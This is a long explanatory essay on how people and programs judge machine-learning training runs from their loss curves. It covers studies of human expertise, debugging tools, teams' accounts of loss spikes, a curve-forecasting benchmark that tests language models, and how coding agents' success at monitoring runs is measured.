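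The choice of settings made a large difference. When the researchers drew 320 configurations at random, accuracy averaged 41.8%, with a standard deviation of 24.3 points. The participants' final choices averaged 55.9%, with a standard deviation of 26.3. (The best of 15 random configurations would be a fairer comparison than the average of 320, but the paper doesn't give it.)

People with more months of deep-learning experience tended to finish with higher accuracy. The rank correlation between experience and accuracy was 0.60, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. With only 31 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. More experienced people also needed fewer attempts to reach 25% and 50% accuracy.

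Participants could attach a ready-made comment to each setting to explain why they chose it. Use of the comment "It is just a guess" fell with experience (rank correlation −0.58).

### What the experiment leaves open

The 0.60 may overstate how much experience improves curve reading, because the experienced participants also started differently. A large majority of them began with all 11 optional settings at their defaults, whereas the novices started changing them straight away. Everyone who began with the defaults ended above 50% accuracy. Much of the experts' advantage could therefore come from leaving the optional settings alone at first, a rule that can be taught in one sentence. The novices who learned to sex chicks from a short instruction made a similar gain without years of practice.

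An expert could have done just as well in this experiment without looking at the live loss. Anand and colleagues don't report how often people cancelled runs, how early, or whether those runs would have turned out badly. That analysis may still be possible, because the researchers published their data and every participant's runs used the same seed. Someone could retrain the cancelled configurations to the end and count how many turn out well. This would directly measure, on a small scale, how well people judge a run from its beginning.

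The researchers also couldn't assign experience at random. They recruited most of the experienced participants through their own deep-learning course, and the novices through posters and email lists in other fields, so the two groups probably differed in programming skill and in how much they cared about the task. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that programming or general machine-learning experience might predict performance better than months of deep-learning experience.

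The 11 people in the expert group had more than nine months of experience, the 12 in the middle group had less than nine months, and the 8 novices had none. "Expert" is a generous label compared with the radiologists in the half-second experiments, who had about 20 years of experience.

The comparison between the three groups uses Levene's test, which checks whether groups differ in spread rather than in average score, so the correlation is the main evidence that experienced people did better. The comments are also unreliable. Novices, who by definition had no experience of deep learning, attributed 22% of their values to past experience, apparently because they confused it with what they learned from earlier attempts in the same session. Experienced people may also be less willing to admit that they are guessing.

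A modified version of the experiment could isolate the effect of curve reading by hiding the live loss from a random half of the participants and telling everyone to start from the defaults. If experts who could not see the loss kept their whole lead, the lead did not come from reading the curve.

No later study appears to have shown people training curves and scored their judgements. *Who's the Leader?* (2025) observed eight novices debugging a machine-learning program with ChatGPT, but it studied how they relied on the chatbot, not how they read plots. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared 11 language models with eight other methods of forecasting training curves, but they did not test people. Citing lecture notes from 2016, their paper describes how a researcher reads the configuration, watches the start of the curve and stops a run that shows no promise. This description is believable,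 but nobody seems to have measured how well people do this.

### What tool-builders learned from their users

Designers of debugging tools have watched practitioners more closely, though usually only a few of them. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2018) spent about nine months building *DeepTracker*, a display for training logs, with three experts on image-recognition networks, whom they met every week.

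The experts described what they looked for in a run. Loss and error should fall over time, and a steady rise or violent fluctuation in training loss may mean trouble. A large gap between training and validation error suggests overfitting, while no gap at all may mean that the network has too little capacity. Each update should change the weights by about a thousandth of their size. When the overall error stops falling, it is better to keep the learning rate where it is for a while than to lower it immediately. The experts knew this from experience but were curious about what the model was doing in the meantime.

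The researchers then trained a 50-layer network on photographs from 1,000 classes and showed the experts the log at several levels of detail. The experts were familiar with the pattern in the overall error curve, which dropped suddenly twice when the learning rate was reduced. The curves for single classes were new to them. The network learned some classes within a few iterations and never learned others. The experts had expected the error for each class to fall steadily, but in many classes it jumped. At one point, nearly all the validation images of mushrooms switched between correct and incorrect classification at the same time.

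The display also revealed two filters, small pattern detectors in the network's first layer, whose weights never changed during the run. This was "a total surprise" to the experts, who suspected that too high a learning rate at the start had left the filters permanently inactive. Switching off both filters didn't affect accuracy, whereas switching off other filters in that layer caused thousands of extra errors, so the experts removed the two. This test couldn't confirm that the learning rate was the cause, which would have required another run with a lower initial rate. Other patterns, such as a few filters that kept changing a great deal late in training, remained unexplained.

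These experts knew the summary curves they saw every day, but their expectations about the detail beneath those curves were wrong. That fits the finding that radiologists' skill is narrow, but three people are a very small sample, and they had helped design the tool. The researchers also showed it to about 20 people at a workshop and 12 others working on image search. Both groups reacted favourably, but nobody measured whether the tool helped them read a run more accurately.

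Schoop, Huang and Hartmann (2021) tested whether their tool, UMLAUT, helped people debug training programs. They gave 15 people two short programs for training an image classifier. Each program contained three planted bugs that lowered accuracy without producing an error message, such as a learning rate of −1,000 instead of 0.001. The participants knew the basics of machine learning but weren't experts. They had 15 minutes for each program and could use UMLAUT for only one of them. They found an average of 2.8 bugs and fixed 2.5 with the tool, compared with 1.8 found and 1.5 fixed without it.

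This is good evidence that the tool helps people find bugs, but not much evidence about how people read curves. The tool plots loss and accuracy, but it also prints a message that names the likely fault and often suggests code to fix it, so a participant could do well without looking at the plots. The researchers collected the tool's ten checks mainly from lecture notes, textbooks, courses and blogs, not by watching experts at work.

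One of those checks warns of overfitting whenever validation loss rises from one pass through the data to the next while training loss doesn't. Both losses jitter, so a healthy run can easily trigger it. In the paper's worked example, an imaginary user ignores the warning after seeing that validation loss rose only slightly in two places and the overall trend was fine. The rule doesn't compare the size of a rise with the noise, so a skilled reader has to.

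One participant worried that the tool made them less likely to scrutinise parts of the program it hadn't flagged. When they worked without it, they "felt more compelled to look at the entire program top to bottom". The study didn't test whether other people reacted the same way.

Schneider and colleagues evaluated COCKPIT, the tool that can tell apart two runs with the same loss curve, without human participants, and they leave a larger user study to future work. Their examples show how an experienced reader could misread a run. In one, the loss stayed flat and the gradient norm stayed small for about 100 steps, which looks like a network with badly chosen starting weights, but then training began to progress quickly. A measure of the loss surface's curvature had been falling the whole time, but most practitioners don't plot it.

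### Cases where someone found the cause

The best evidence of how skilled people read diagnostics during real training runs is in the teams' own accounts. Each describes what people saw, how they interpreted it, what they did and sometimes whether they were right. But teams choose which episodes to write up, often after they know how the run ended. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, warns that its retrospective on an 8-billion-parameter model was written after the run and may contain minor inaccuracies.

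Sometimes a reader has to notice what a plot leaves out. In *What do loss curves for LLMs look like?* (2022), Stella Biderman, who posts as BlancheMinerva, was puzzled that the loss curve for GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, lacked the distinct early phase seen in a well-known OpenAI plot of smaller models. Biderman asked about this in an online chat group, and within an hour someone called thrasher pointed out that Biderman's plot started too far to the right.

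Biderman's loss log began at step 300. At 3.1 million tokens a step, the model had by then processed nearly a billion tokens. According to the thread, the early phase ends at about 20 million tokens, which would be the seventh step, or at 0.05% of training, which would be 200 million tokens, or step 65. By either figure, the phase ended before the log began, which confirms the explanation, although nobody could recover the missing part of the curve. The observer could not have worked this out from the shape of the line without looking at the axis and knowing how much data a step covers.

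The fullest account of recent troubleshooting is Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, published in October 2025. It describes how a team trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 11 trillion tokens. The team had to solve four problems before the run worked, and it then took nearly a month on 384 chips.

| What the team saw | First suspicion | How the team checked | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
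| Training speed fell steeply within hours | Faulty hardware | The falls coincided with delays in reading from disk | The storage system kept removing parts of the dataset and fetching them back |
| Speed still dropped repeatedly after the team moved the data | Faulty hardware | The drops also occurred on any single machine, shrank when the planned run was shorter, and vanished with different data-loading software | The old software built an index that grew with the number of steps |
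| The loss looked noisier with the new software | A shuffling fault like one from years before | Team members inspected the software | It read successive pieces of each document in order |
| Evaluation scores lagged behind those of a smaller model | A fault in splitting the model across chips | The team trained a small model with and without the split | Chips that shared a model started from the same random seed |

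The noisy loss is the clearest recorded case of someone recognising a fault from the look of a curve. The previous software had produced a smoother line, and the difference "rang a bell" because, a few years earlier, the team had traced small spikes to a bug that shuffled documents but not the pieces of text within a batch. The new software had a similar flaw, so one long file of poor-quality code could fill a batch. After the team reshuffled the data and relaunched the run, the loss was smooth.

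This resembles Klein's recognition-primed decision, except that the idea here came from a single old case, whereas the fire commanders Klein studied rarely recalled one particular earlier fire. The team used the old case only to decide where to look, and then checked the software. A newcomer who had not been there for the earlier bug might have attributed the noise to ordinary variation between batches.

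For two days, the team saw no sign of a problem in the logs. After about a trillion tokens, they compared the model's benchmark scores with those of an older model at the same stage. The new model was doing worse, even though it was nearly twice the size and had better data. Its scores were still rising, but too slowly, and the team could not see this from the loss curve, which was still falling.

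The team had already tested nearly every other difference between the two models, so the splitting method was the most likely cause. Small runs with and without splitting confirmed the fault, and the two kinds of run matched once each chip had its own seed. The team found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap, then restarted training from the beginning. The loss curve alone gave no reason to stop the run. Saved checkpoints from the older model exposed the fault by showing how fast the scores should have been rising.

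### Cures without a confirmed cause

Other teams got rid of a problem without establishing its cause as firmly. Marin began training a 32-billion-parameter model with a standard design and its best data mixture from the 8-billion-parameter model, but persistent loss spikes appeared around step 70,000 (*Training Marin 32B*, Google Open Source Blog, 2025).

The run was otherwise ahead of its smaller predecessor, and at first the engineers kept the design unchanged. According to Marin's running notes, they clipped the gradient more tightly, skipped steps with an unusual loss or gradient, and limited the size of the weight updates, but none of this made much difference. Mukherjee adds in *qk norm* that they tried a different optimiser.

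The engineers had noticed that a spike in update size always came before a spike in the loss, so they had high hopes for limiting the updates. If they were right about the pattern, spikes in update size were a reliable warning. But limiting the updates didn't prevent the loss spikes, which suggests that something else caused both. A researcher can learn to predict trouble from a sign like this and still choose the wrong remedy.

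The run then had what the notes call the "Bad Spike", after which the loss did not return to its earlier level. Marin's retrospective reports that the team solved the problem by switching to a design with *QK-Norm*. This is an extra step that rescales the numbers a language model compares when it works out which earlier words matter, so that the resulting scores cannot grow without limit. The fix worked, so runaway scores were probably the cause. This is weaker evidence than Hugging Face's paired runs, because the team changed the design of one model partway through its training. The team found two unrelated faults only in the last phase of the run: questions from a mathematics benchmark had got into the training data, and the method of shuffling the data was flawed.

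The BLOOM language model is a harder case to learn from. Before training it, its engineers experimented with a 104-billion-parameter version, which kept diverging. The curves in *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* show each restart getting a little further before the loss rose again. The engineers mainly blamed a number format with a narrow range and a lot of garbage in the data. For the full 176-billion-parameter model, they switched to a format with a wider range, used much cleaner data and added a normalisation layer. That run had a single spike and recovered in 200 steps. Together, the changes clearly worked, but the engineers made them all at once, so the curves can't show which ones mattered.

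The same gallery includes runs of IDEFICS, an 80-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of two datasets. The engineers plotted the loss on each dataset separately as well as the average. Some spikes appeared in both lines and others in only one, a difference the average alone would not show. A spike in only one line might point to a problem with the data, and a spike in both to a problem with the weights, but the gallery includes no test of this.

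Researchers can also mistake a name for an explanation. In another of the gallery's plots, the loss of a model training on batches of only eight samples fell from 4 to 2.5 in about 60 steps, after a long period of slow progress. A colleague called it "the grokking moment", after a term for a model that abruptly starts to generalise. Other researchers can recognise the kind of curve from that label, but it isn't evidence that the model had begun to generalise, and the gallery includes no test of whether it had.

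Checking a proposed cause takes a lot of work, which helps to explain why so many remain guesses. According to the gallery, anyone who inspects the batch just before a spike will probably find nothing unusual, because the trouble may have started many steps earlier and a single batch can contain as much text as a book. Hugging Face could confirm its diagnosis because a much smaller run showed the same fault. A spike that appears only after months of training on a very large model can't be checked this way, and an engineer who gets the run going again has little reason to spend another month finding the cause.

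### How newcomers learn to read curves now

Galleries are the most obvious teaching material, and a newcomer can look through one in ten minutes. But people save the curves that surprised them, so a gallery is a poor guide to how common each pattern is. Most of the plots in *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* show something wrong or at least odd, so someone who learned from them alone would expect trouble too often.

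A second weakness is that some of a gallery's labels are guesses. If a gallery attributes most spikes to bad data, newcomers will learn to associate spikes with bad data, even though Chen and colleagues' results count against that explanation. A gallery also shows each curve complete, so readers never have to decide what to do while the outcome is still unknown.

Published curves of healthy runs would help newcomers learn what normal training looks like. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) covers three models that finished training without a loss spike. For the largest, which trained on 17 trillion tokens, it shows the whole loss curve without smoothing or dropped points, and marks where the batch size and data mixture changed. A newcomer can see how much an undisturbed curve jitters and how a change of data affects it. Plots with these changes marked are better for practice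 than unlabeled curves, because someone reading a real run would normally know the schedule.

Written guides take the opposite approach to a gallery, starting from a description and listing what to check. The Kempner Institute's *Debug training regressions* sorts problems by "shape". In Shape 5, a run's training loss matches that of a good run but its benchmark scores are worse than expected, which is close to what happened to SmolLM3. Such a guide helps most with problems a newcomer would not think to look for, and less with the perceptual part of the task, deciding whether a noisy curve has a given shape.

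Courses also teach rules for reading training runs. To describe how a researcher watches a run, Zhao and colleagues cite lecture notes from Andrej Karpathy's part of a Stanford course, under the heading "Babysitting the learning process". Google's machine-learning course pairs common curve shapes with remedies. Students can learn these pairs quickly, but a real oscillating curve halfway through a run is much harder to classify than a clean example.

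Shared dashboards come closer to the practice that helped novices in the laboratory. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* is a public index that gives a short conclusion for many of the project's experiments, with links to an online discussion and a page of plots. The conclusion for one experiment, which added a term to the loss, is "seems not harmful. We'll use it." A newcomer could open the plots first, form an opinion and then compare it with the team's, but would have to avoid reading the conclusion, which the index prints next to the link. The conclusion also records what the team decided, and the team may have been wrong.

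Newcomers presumably learn a lot by sitting next to a colleague who reads runs well. The colleague can point at the axis, mention that the data changed yesterday, or remember a similar bug from three years ago. Biderman's question to the chat group is one of the few such exchanges on record, because Biderman wrote about it. When a colleague says "that's fine" and closes the plot, the newcomer hears an opinion but doesn't learn whether it was right unless they both check later how the run turned out.

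The interview method that uncovered the nurses' unspoken signs of infection in newborn babies would suit this problem well. An interviewer would take an engineer through one run, plot by plot, asking what they noticed, what they expected to happen next and what would have changed their mind. The interviewer could also use the saved logs to check the engineer's memory of what was on the screen, which is an advantage over the interviews with fire commanders. Nobody appears to have published interviews of this kind with people who watch training runs.

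## Tests of how much the start of a training curve reveals

A researcher can reliably judge an unfinished run at a glance only if the visible part of the run contains signs of what comes next. One way to look for such signs is to take finished runs, hide everything after the early part, and forecast the rest. Researchers have done this with real training runs for over a decade, using programs rather than people to make the forecasts.

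### Programs that continue a curve

The work began as an attempt to copy a human ability that the researchers assumed rather than demonstrated. In *Speeding up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2015) noted that people quickly detect poor settings, which gives them an advantage over automatic searches. In a poster on an earlier version, *Extrapolating Learning Curves of Deep Neural Networks*, they wrote that an expert needs very few training steps to tell good settings from bad.

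Accuracy usually rises steeply and then flattens, and the program by Domhan and colleagues relied on this pattern. Many formulas have this shape, such as *y* = *c* − *a* · *t*^(−α), where *t* counts passes through the data. With *c* = 0.80, *a* = 0.50 and α = 0.5, accuracy is 0.30 after one pass, 0.55 after four and 0.75 after 100. The program combined 11 such formulas in a weighted sum. Many combinations fit the visible part of a curve about equally well, so the program sampled a large number of them and continued each one to the end. If nearly all of them finished below the best result so far, the search could abandon the run. In a simulation, this cut total computing time by a factor of 2.7.

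*Learning Curve Prediction with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, Falkner and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to learn from runs with other settings. (This Klein is not the psychologist who studied fire commanders.) But sampling was slow, and the extended version needed retraining whenever more of a curve came in. *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues, 2023) avoided these problems by training a neural network on artificial curves built from three formulas. The network, LC-PFN, produces a range of likely continuations in one step, more than 10,000 times faster than sampling. Using it to stop unpromising runs made searches two to six times faster on 45 of 53 datasets.

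Even so, few people used curve extrapolation in practice. According to Adriaensen and colleagues, leading search methods kept to the cruder assumption that curves mostly do not cross, so the run in front will stay in front. They suggest this is partly because some curves behave chaotically. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) argues for the even simpler rule of dropping poor settings after one pass through the data.

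### The TEA LEAVES benchmark

Curve fitters use no information about the experiment behind the curve. In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues published TEA LEAVES, a test for forecasters that can also use a run's settings, description and code. It contains 682 public language-model training runs. Of these, 150 are pretraining runs, 150 are fine-tuning runs and 150 are reinforcement learning runs, in which the model's own attempts earn a score called a reward. The other 232 are community runs that 184 authors uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The forecaster gets the first 20% of a run's curve and predicts its value at eight later points, the last at the end of the run.

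For pretraining and fine-tuning, the visible part of the curve is ten numbers, each an average over 2% of the run. For one tiny model they were 11.21, 10.24, 9.44, 8.73, 8.18, 7.75, 7.47, 7.19, 6.96 and 6.79. From these and the accompanying information, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 predicted a final loss of 4.98, and the actual loss was 5.14.

The benchmark compares every forecast with the simplest one possible, repeating the last visible value. The *skill score* is

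*S* = 1 − (forecast's average error) / (average error of repeating the last value).

If a forecast is off by 0.068 on average and repeating the last value is off by 0.20, the ratio is 0.34 and the skill is 0.66. A perfect forecast scores 1, one as accurate as repeating the last value scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. For the tiny model above, the errors were 0.045 and 1.24, which gives a skill of 0.96, far above Claude Opus 5's usual score.

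To combine runs, the team takes the geometric mean of the ratios, so halving the error on one run and doubling it on another cancel out. With ratios of 0.25 on one run and 1.5 on another, the mean is √(0.25 × 1.5) ≈ 0.61 and the skill is 1 − 0.61 = 0.39. A skill of 0.66 means that the error is typically about a third of the baseline's, not that the forecaster is right 66% of the time.

### Smooth, noisy and sparse curves

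The table compares LC-PFN, which sees only the curve, with Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which see everything.

| Runs | LC-PFN | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (loss) | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning (loss) | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Reinforcement learning (mostly reward) | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Community runs (mixed) | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

On pretraining runs, a program that knows only what curves generally look like does about as well as a language model that has read the code, and the differences are small enough to be chance. The early shape of a smooth loss curve must therefore contain most of the information needed to predict the rest. The two language models already had a skill of 0.51 to 0.54 when they saw only the first tenth of the run.

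The models might have memorized some of these public runs during training. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues collected 129 runs that started after 26 September 2026, too late to be in either model's training data. Both models scored 0.74 on them. Most were smooth pretraining runs, so the result is weak evidence about harder cases.

Reward curves are much harder to predict, because the noise in the visible part can be as large as the trend. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which equalled GPT-5.6 Sol on fine-tuning, scored −0.15 on reinforcement learning, where it kept predicting improvement that did not come.

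Community runs are even harder to forecast, largely because their logs are sparse. Each 2% stretch contained a median of 7 measurements, compared with 59 in the other loss runs. The team thinned well-logged curves to the same density, added similar noise, and fitted the best smooth line to each whole run. These lines fitted almost as badly as those for community runs, so even a forecaster who knew the outcome would have struggled. Reward curves also accounted for much of the difficulty. On the community's reinforcement-learning runs, three of the language models did no better than repeating the last value.

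### Runs that are about to fail

Every run in those four sets finished, so the team matched 100 failed runs with 200 healthy ones to test whether failure is visible in advance. The failures included lasting jumps in loss, collapses in reward and invalid numbers. Each forecaster saw a stretch of log that covered a tenth of the planned run and ended shortly before the failure.

When the stretch ended 2% of the planned run before the failure, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both had an AUC of 0.73. When it ended 10% before, their AUCs were 0.61 and 0.67. LC-PFN did no better than guessing at any distance, perhaps because the artificial curves it was trained on always end better than they begin.

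A second test was closer to real monitoring. Each monitor checked a run at up to four points and could raise one alarm, at a threshold that allowed about one false alarm per five healthy runs. Random alarms at that rate would catch roughly a fifth of the failures. A rule based on loss spikes caught 17%, a rule based on the gradient norm 30%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 36%. The best monitor was a set of decision trees that used simple statistics of the curve, and it caught 41%. (A threshold on how far the model had drifted from its starting point caught 51%, but the team had used the same measurement to label 38 of the failures.)

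Acting on these alarms could waste more compute than it saved. Stopping at every alarm from the decision trees would have saved an average of 20% of each failed run's budget and wasted 17% of each healthy run's. If 50 runs in 1,000 fail, only one alarm in ten would be right, and stopping at every alarm would save the equivalent of 10 full runs while wasting about 160.

The team sorted 90 of the explanations that the language models gave for their alarms. The run's settings came up in 77% of the explanations for false alarms and 50% of those for correct early alarms. Explanations for the correct early alarms more often cited the shape of the curve and the gradient norm. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, but the pattern suggests that unusual settings are a poor reason to expect failure.

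### What helped the forecasters

The largest gain came from seeing similar runs. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three past runs with similar settings, chosen from a database of 1,726, and its error on loss curves fell by 39%. Three runs chosen at random lowered the error by only 3%, which could be chance. Similar runs could also mislead the model, as exemplar theory would predict for remembered cases. Its error more than doubled on at least a tenth of the questions.

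Knowing what a design choice does also helped, particularly when the early curve was misleading. In pretraining runs where warmup filled at least half of the visible part of the curve, seeing the settings, description and code reduced Claude Opus 5's error by 36%.

The team then tested this knowledge directly by training 72 copies of a small model for 500 steps each. In half of them, a code change at step 150 stopped updates to the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token. The forecasting models saw only the first 100 steps, before the change took effect. They did no better than chance at predicting from the curves which of two runs would finish with the lower loss. With a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were right about all 36 pairs.

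Someone who assumed that every change does harm would also have been right about all 36. The team therefore trained another 72 runs, in which some changes raised the final loss and others lowered it. With descriptions, GPT-5.6 Sol judged all 36 new pairs correctly, and Claude Opus 5 judged 35 correctly. In a further 18 pairs, the run with the better final loss had the worse loss at step 100. Both models got all 18 wrong from the curves and all 18 right with the descriptions.

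These effects were large and came from a single mechanism. On a subtler question, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that a longer learning-rate decay would raise the final loss by 0.09, but it lowered the loss by 0.011.

In most real experiments, the curve that is ahead early stays ahead. In 24 groups of related pretraining or fine-tuning runs, the team compared the leader with every other run after 6%, 10% and 20% of training. The other run finished clearly lower than the leader in only 39 of 603 comparisons, which supports the crude assumption that curves rarely cross. Forecasts still saved computing time on two sets of pretraining runs, where GPT-5.6 Sol could pick one run per group to continue and end up very close to the best result. Keeping the early leaders worked as well only when a quarter or half of the runs were continued. On fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the model's forecasts were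 no better than keeping the leaders.

### What did not help

Giving the models a more detailed loss curve made no difference to the strongest ones, though it helped a weaker one. When the team averaged the loss over each 0.2% of the run instead of each 2%, GPT-5.6 Sol had ten times as many numbers, but its typical error stayed the same. Ten averages therefore contain nearly everything the strongest models can use to forecast a smooth curve.

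Such averages hide details that a forecaster can ignore but someone looking for a fault may need. In the invented run of 10,000 steps, each average would cover 200 steps, so the one-step spike of 1.00 would raise one average by only 0.005. The jitter that reminded the SmolLM3 team of an old shuffling bug would probably disappear too.

Tools added little. The team let both models work as agents for up to twenty turns, during which they could open files, run Python and fit curves. This cost two to five times as much as a single answer. The only clear improvement for either model was a 0.09 rise in Claude Opus 5's skill on fine-tuning.

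Extra information could also make predictions worse. On fine-tuning runs that passed through the same data several times, Claude Opus 5's skill fell from 0.57 to 0.01 once it saw the settings, description and code as well as the curve. Nearly all of its explanations mentioned memorisation or overfitting, and it typically predicted a fall in loss 2.7 times the actual one. In one run, the loss was 0.625 at the cut-off and 0.526 at the end. The model predicted 0.535 from the curve alone and 0.210 with the full information. A person who knows the theory could easily make the same mistake of correctly expecting the loss to fall but greatly overestimating how far.

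### How much random seeds matter

Some gaps between curves are meaningless. Two runs with identical settings but different random seeds end differently, because the seed determines things like the starting weights and the order of the data.

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image classifier with 10,000 seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02% and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. In longer runs with 500 seeds, the standard deviation was 0.20 points, and the spread did not narrow with further training.

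The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single run, or 0.28 points for Picard's longer runs. If the scores follow a normal curve, two identical set-ups will differ by half a point or more about one time in thirteen. Trying many changes makes it even easier to mistake chance for improvement. Someone who tries 20 changes that do nothing and keeps the best run can expect it to beat the average by almost 0.4 points.

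The spread was smaller for larger, pretrained image models, with a range of about half a point across 50 seeds. Picard points out that this probably understates the variation, because all the runs started from the same pretrained weights. These are old results on image models, so the exact figures won't carry over to language models. In language models, the variation between seeds also adds to the variation between neighbouring checkpoints that Heineman and colleagues found.

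Zhao and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.006 between seeds in the language-model loss of their small model. Two final losses would have to differ by more than about 0.017 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Partway through training, even runs with the same seed differed by 0.01 to 0.02 on different machines. On an axis cropped to 2.8–3.2, a gap of 0.017 takes up 4% of the height, so a reader could clearly see a difference that chance might explain.

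### What people could learn from the same curves

Without human scores, nobody knows whether a person would do better or worse than LC-PFN. A program's good forecast shows that the early curve contains information, but it doesn't show that people can see it. A person might extrapolate a jagged line poorly by eye, or might do well because they know that the learning rate is about to fall.

The programs' failures are not conclusive either, because the programs read only logged numbers and text. A researcher who suspects a problem can also load a checkpoint and look at what the model writes, and may, like the neonatal nurses, notice signs that nobody has yet described. But anyone who claims to foresee failure from the loss curve alone now needs evidence, since no program in the test could do it reliably.

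Some evidence suggests that practice on past runs teaches a reader to forecast. Zhao and colleagues trained a small language model on 7,724 exercises from 918 logged runs, after which it forecast loss curves as well as Claude Opus 5. Its reward forecasts were worse than repeating the last value, and adding thousands of runs, nearly all of them pretraining, did not fix this. A later version, trained on far more reinforcement-learning runs, had a skill of 0.22 on a different set of such runs. Practice seems to help most with the kind of curve practised, as it did for people who learned to read medical images. The number of runs used to train the model does not indicate how many a person would need.

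A human test would be easy to run. People could look at the same first fifth of each run, predict the final value and get a skill score from the same formula.

### Which signs deserve trust

The table applies Kahneman and Klein's two conditions (valid cues, and practice with quick, clear feedback) to common judgements about training runs. The column on signs draws on the tests above and on teams' records of their own runs. The column on feedback is an inference from how training works, because nobody has measured the feedback researchers get.

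| Judgement | Valid signs? | Quick, clear feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Where a smooth loss curve will end | Yes, if the reader knows the schedule | Clear, but slow on large runs |
| Which of several similar runs will win | Yes, if the gap is larger than seed noise and no setting takes effect later | Only if the losing runs also finish |
| Whether a loss spike will recover | Few at the first step, more as it continues | Often within a few hundred steps |
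| What caused a spike | Few | Rare, because it takes a separate experiment |
| What a rising gradient norm means | Weak without the schedule | Slow, and often unclear |
| Where a reward curve will settle | Weak | Clear at the end, after much noise |
| Whether a run will fail later | Weak, and mostly shortly before the failure | Rare, and stopping the run hides the answer |
| Whether a small gain in an evaluation score is real | Weak | Only if someone repeats the run with other seeds |

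Forecasting a smooth loss curve comes closest to meeting both conditions, at least for someone who trains many small runs and sees them finish. Much of this skill may be knowing the schedule. Loss spikes offer the fastest feedback, but a spike's first step reveals so little that experience should mainly teach researchers to wait a little.

Researchers are probably most overconfident when they predict that a run will fail. Failures are dramatic and easy to remember, but a researcher who stops a run never learns whether the prediction was a false alarm. Explanations of spikes can also go unchallenged for years. Small gains in evaluation scores can mislead researchers less noticeably. The new score appears within minutes and looks like feedback, but it is one sample from a range of possible scores that the researcher has not measured.

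Researchers can get better feedback using the signs they already have. When a run is 20% complete, they could write down a forecast of its final value, then check at the end whether it was more accurate than assuming the value would stay the same. They could also let some suspicious small runs finish, since mistakes on those waste little compute.

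## What an agent's summary of a run leaves out

To forecast the end of a run from its first fifth, a researcher has to check it while it is still going. At some AI companies, agents now do much of this monitoring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorts the text that coding agents produced for the company's researchers by type of work. Every type grew between January and August, and apart from code, technical help and run monitoring grew most notably. By August, each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since the count began in January 2025, though OpenAI's computing power had also grown.

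Researchers at OpenAI may be talking to each other less about their experiments. Several teams held office hours for people whose experiments were in trouble, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI offers this as an anecdote, and much of the help was probably with infrastructure rather than reading curves. Still, a newcomer who attended might have heard a colleague explain a plot.

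In November, OpenAI published a follow-up with the same main title, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, from 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without human help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that researchers in interviews criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", or careless machine-made output. Still, in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

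### What the 79% counts

The headline of Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, makes the figure sound like a hit rate, the share of faults caught. It is the share of tasks that succeeded, and very different monitors could reach it. Suppose agents check 1,000 runs, of which 50 are faulty, and a task succeeds if the verdict is right. An agent that catches 45 of the faults and wrongly flags 205 healthy runs is right 790 times, as is one that misses all 50 faults and wrongly flags 160 healthy runs.

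For its September report, OpenAI measured success by having another AI agent classify the outcome of each task, and it left out tasks whose outcome the agent couldn't determine. The November figures come from an updated method, but anyone who measures success at monitoring has to decide how to treat unclear cases, and training runs produce a lot of them. If 30 of 100 tasks have no clear outcome and an agent succeeds at 79% of the other 70, it has about 55 known successes, and its success rate over all 100 tasks could be anything from roughly 55% to 85%.

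A wrong "all clear" is especially hard to score, because researchers may find the fault much later or never. During the first two days of the SmolLM3 run, an agent that read the logs and reported no problem would have seemed right. Researchers may also have given agents easier tasks as they learned what agents do well, which OpenAI acknowledges could affect its comparison between March and October. Without human scores on the same tasks, nobody can tell whether a researcher would score above or below 79%.

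### An agent inside the plotting software

Researchers elsewhere can get a similar service from their plotting software. In the conference talk *Closing the Loop*, Sweeney (2026) demonstrated ARIA, an agent built into Weights & Biases. In the demonstration project, ARIA had run over 200 experiments on a small language model, changing the code and settings as it went. When Sweeney asked for patterns, ARIA singled out batch size as an influential setting and described a promising design. Sweeney said a person would have needed hours or days to find these patterns.

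Patterns like this need checking. ARIA chose new experiments based on earlier ones, so a change in batch size may have coincided with other improvements, and only a run that changed nothing else would separate their effects. Sweeney also suggested asking for a summary of the highest-performing runs, for instance when someone joins a team or comes back from holiday. This is a quick way to catch up, but a newcomer who relied on it would read only about successes.

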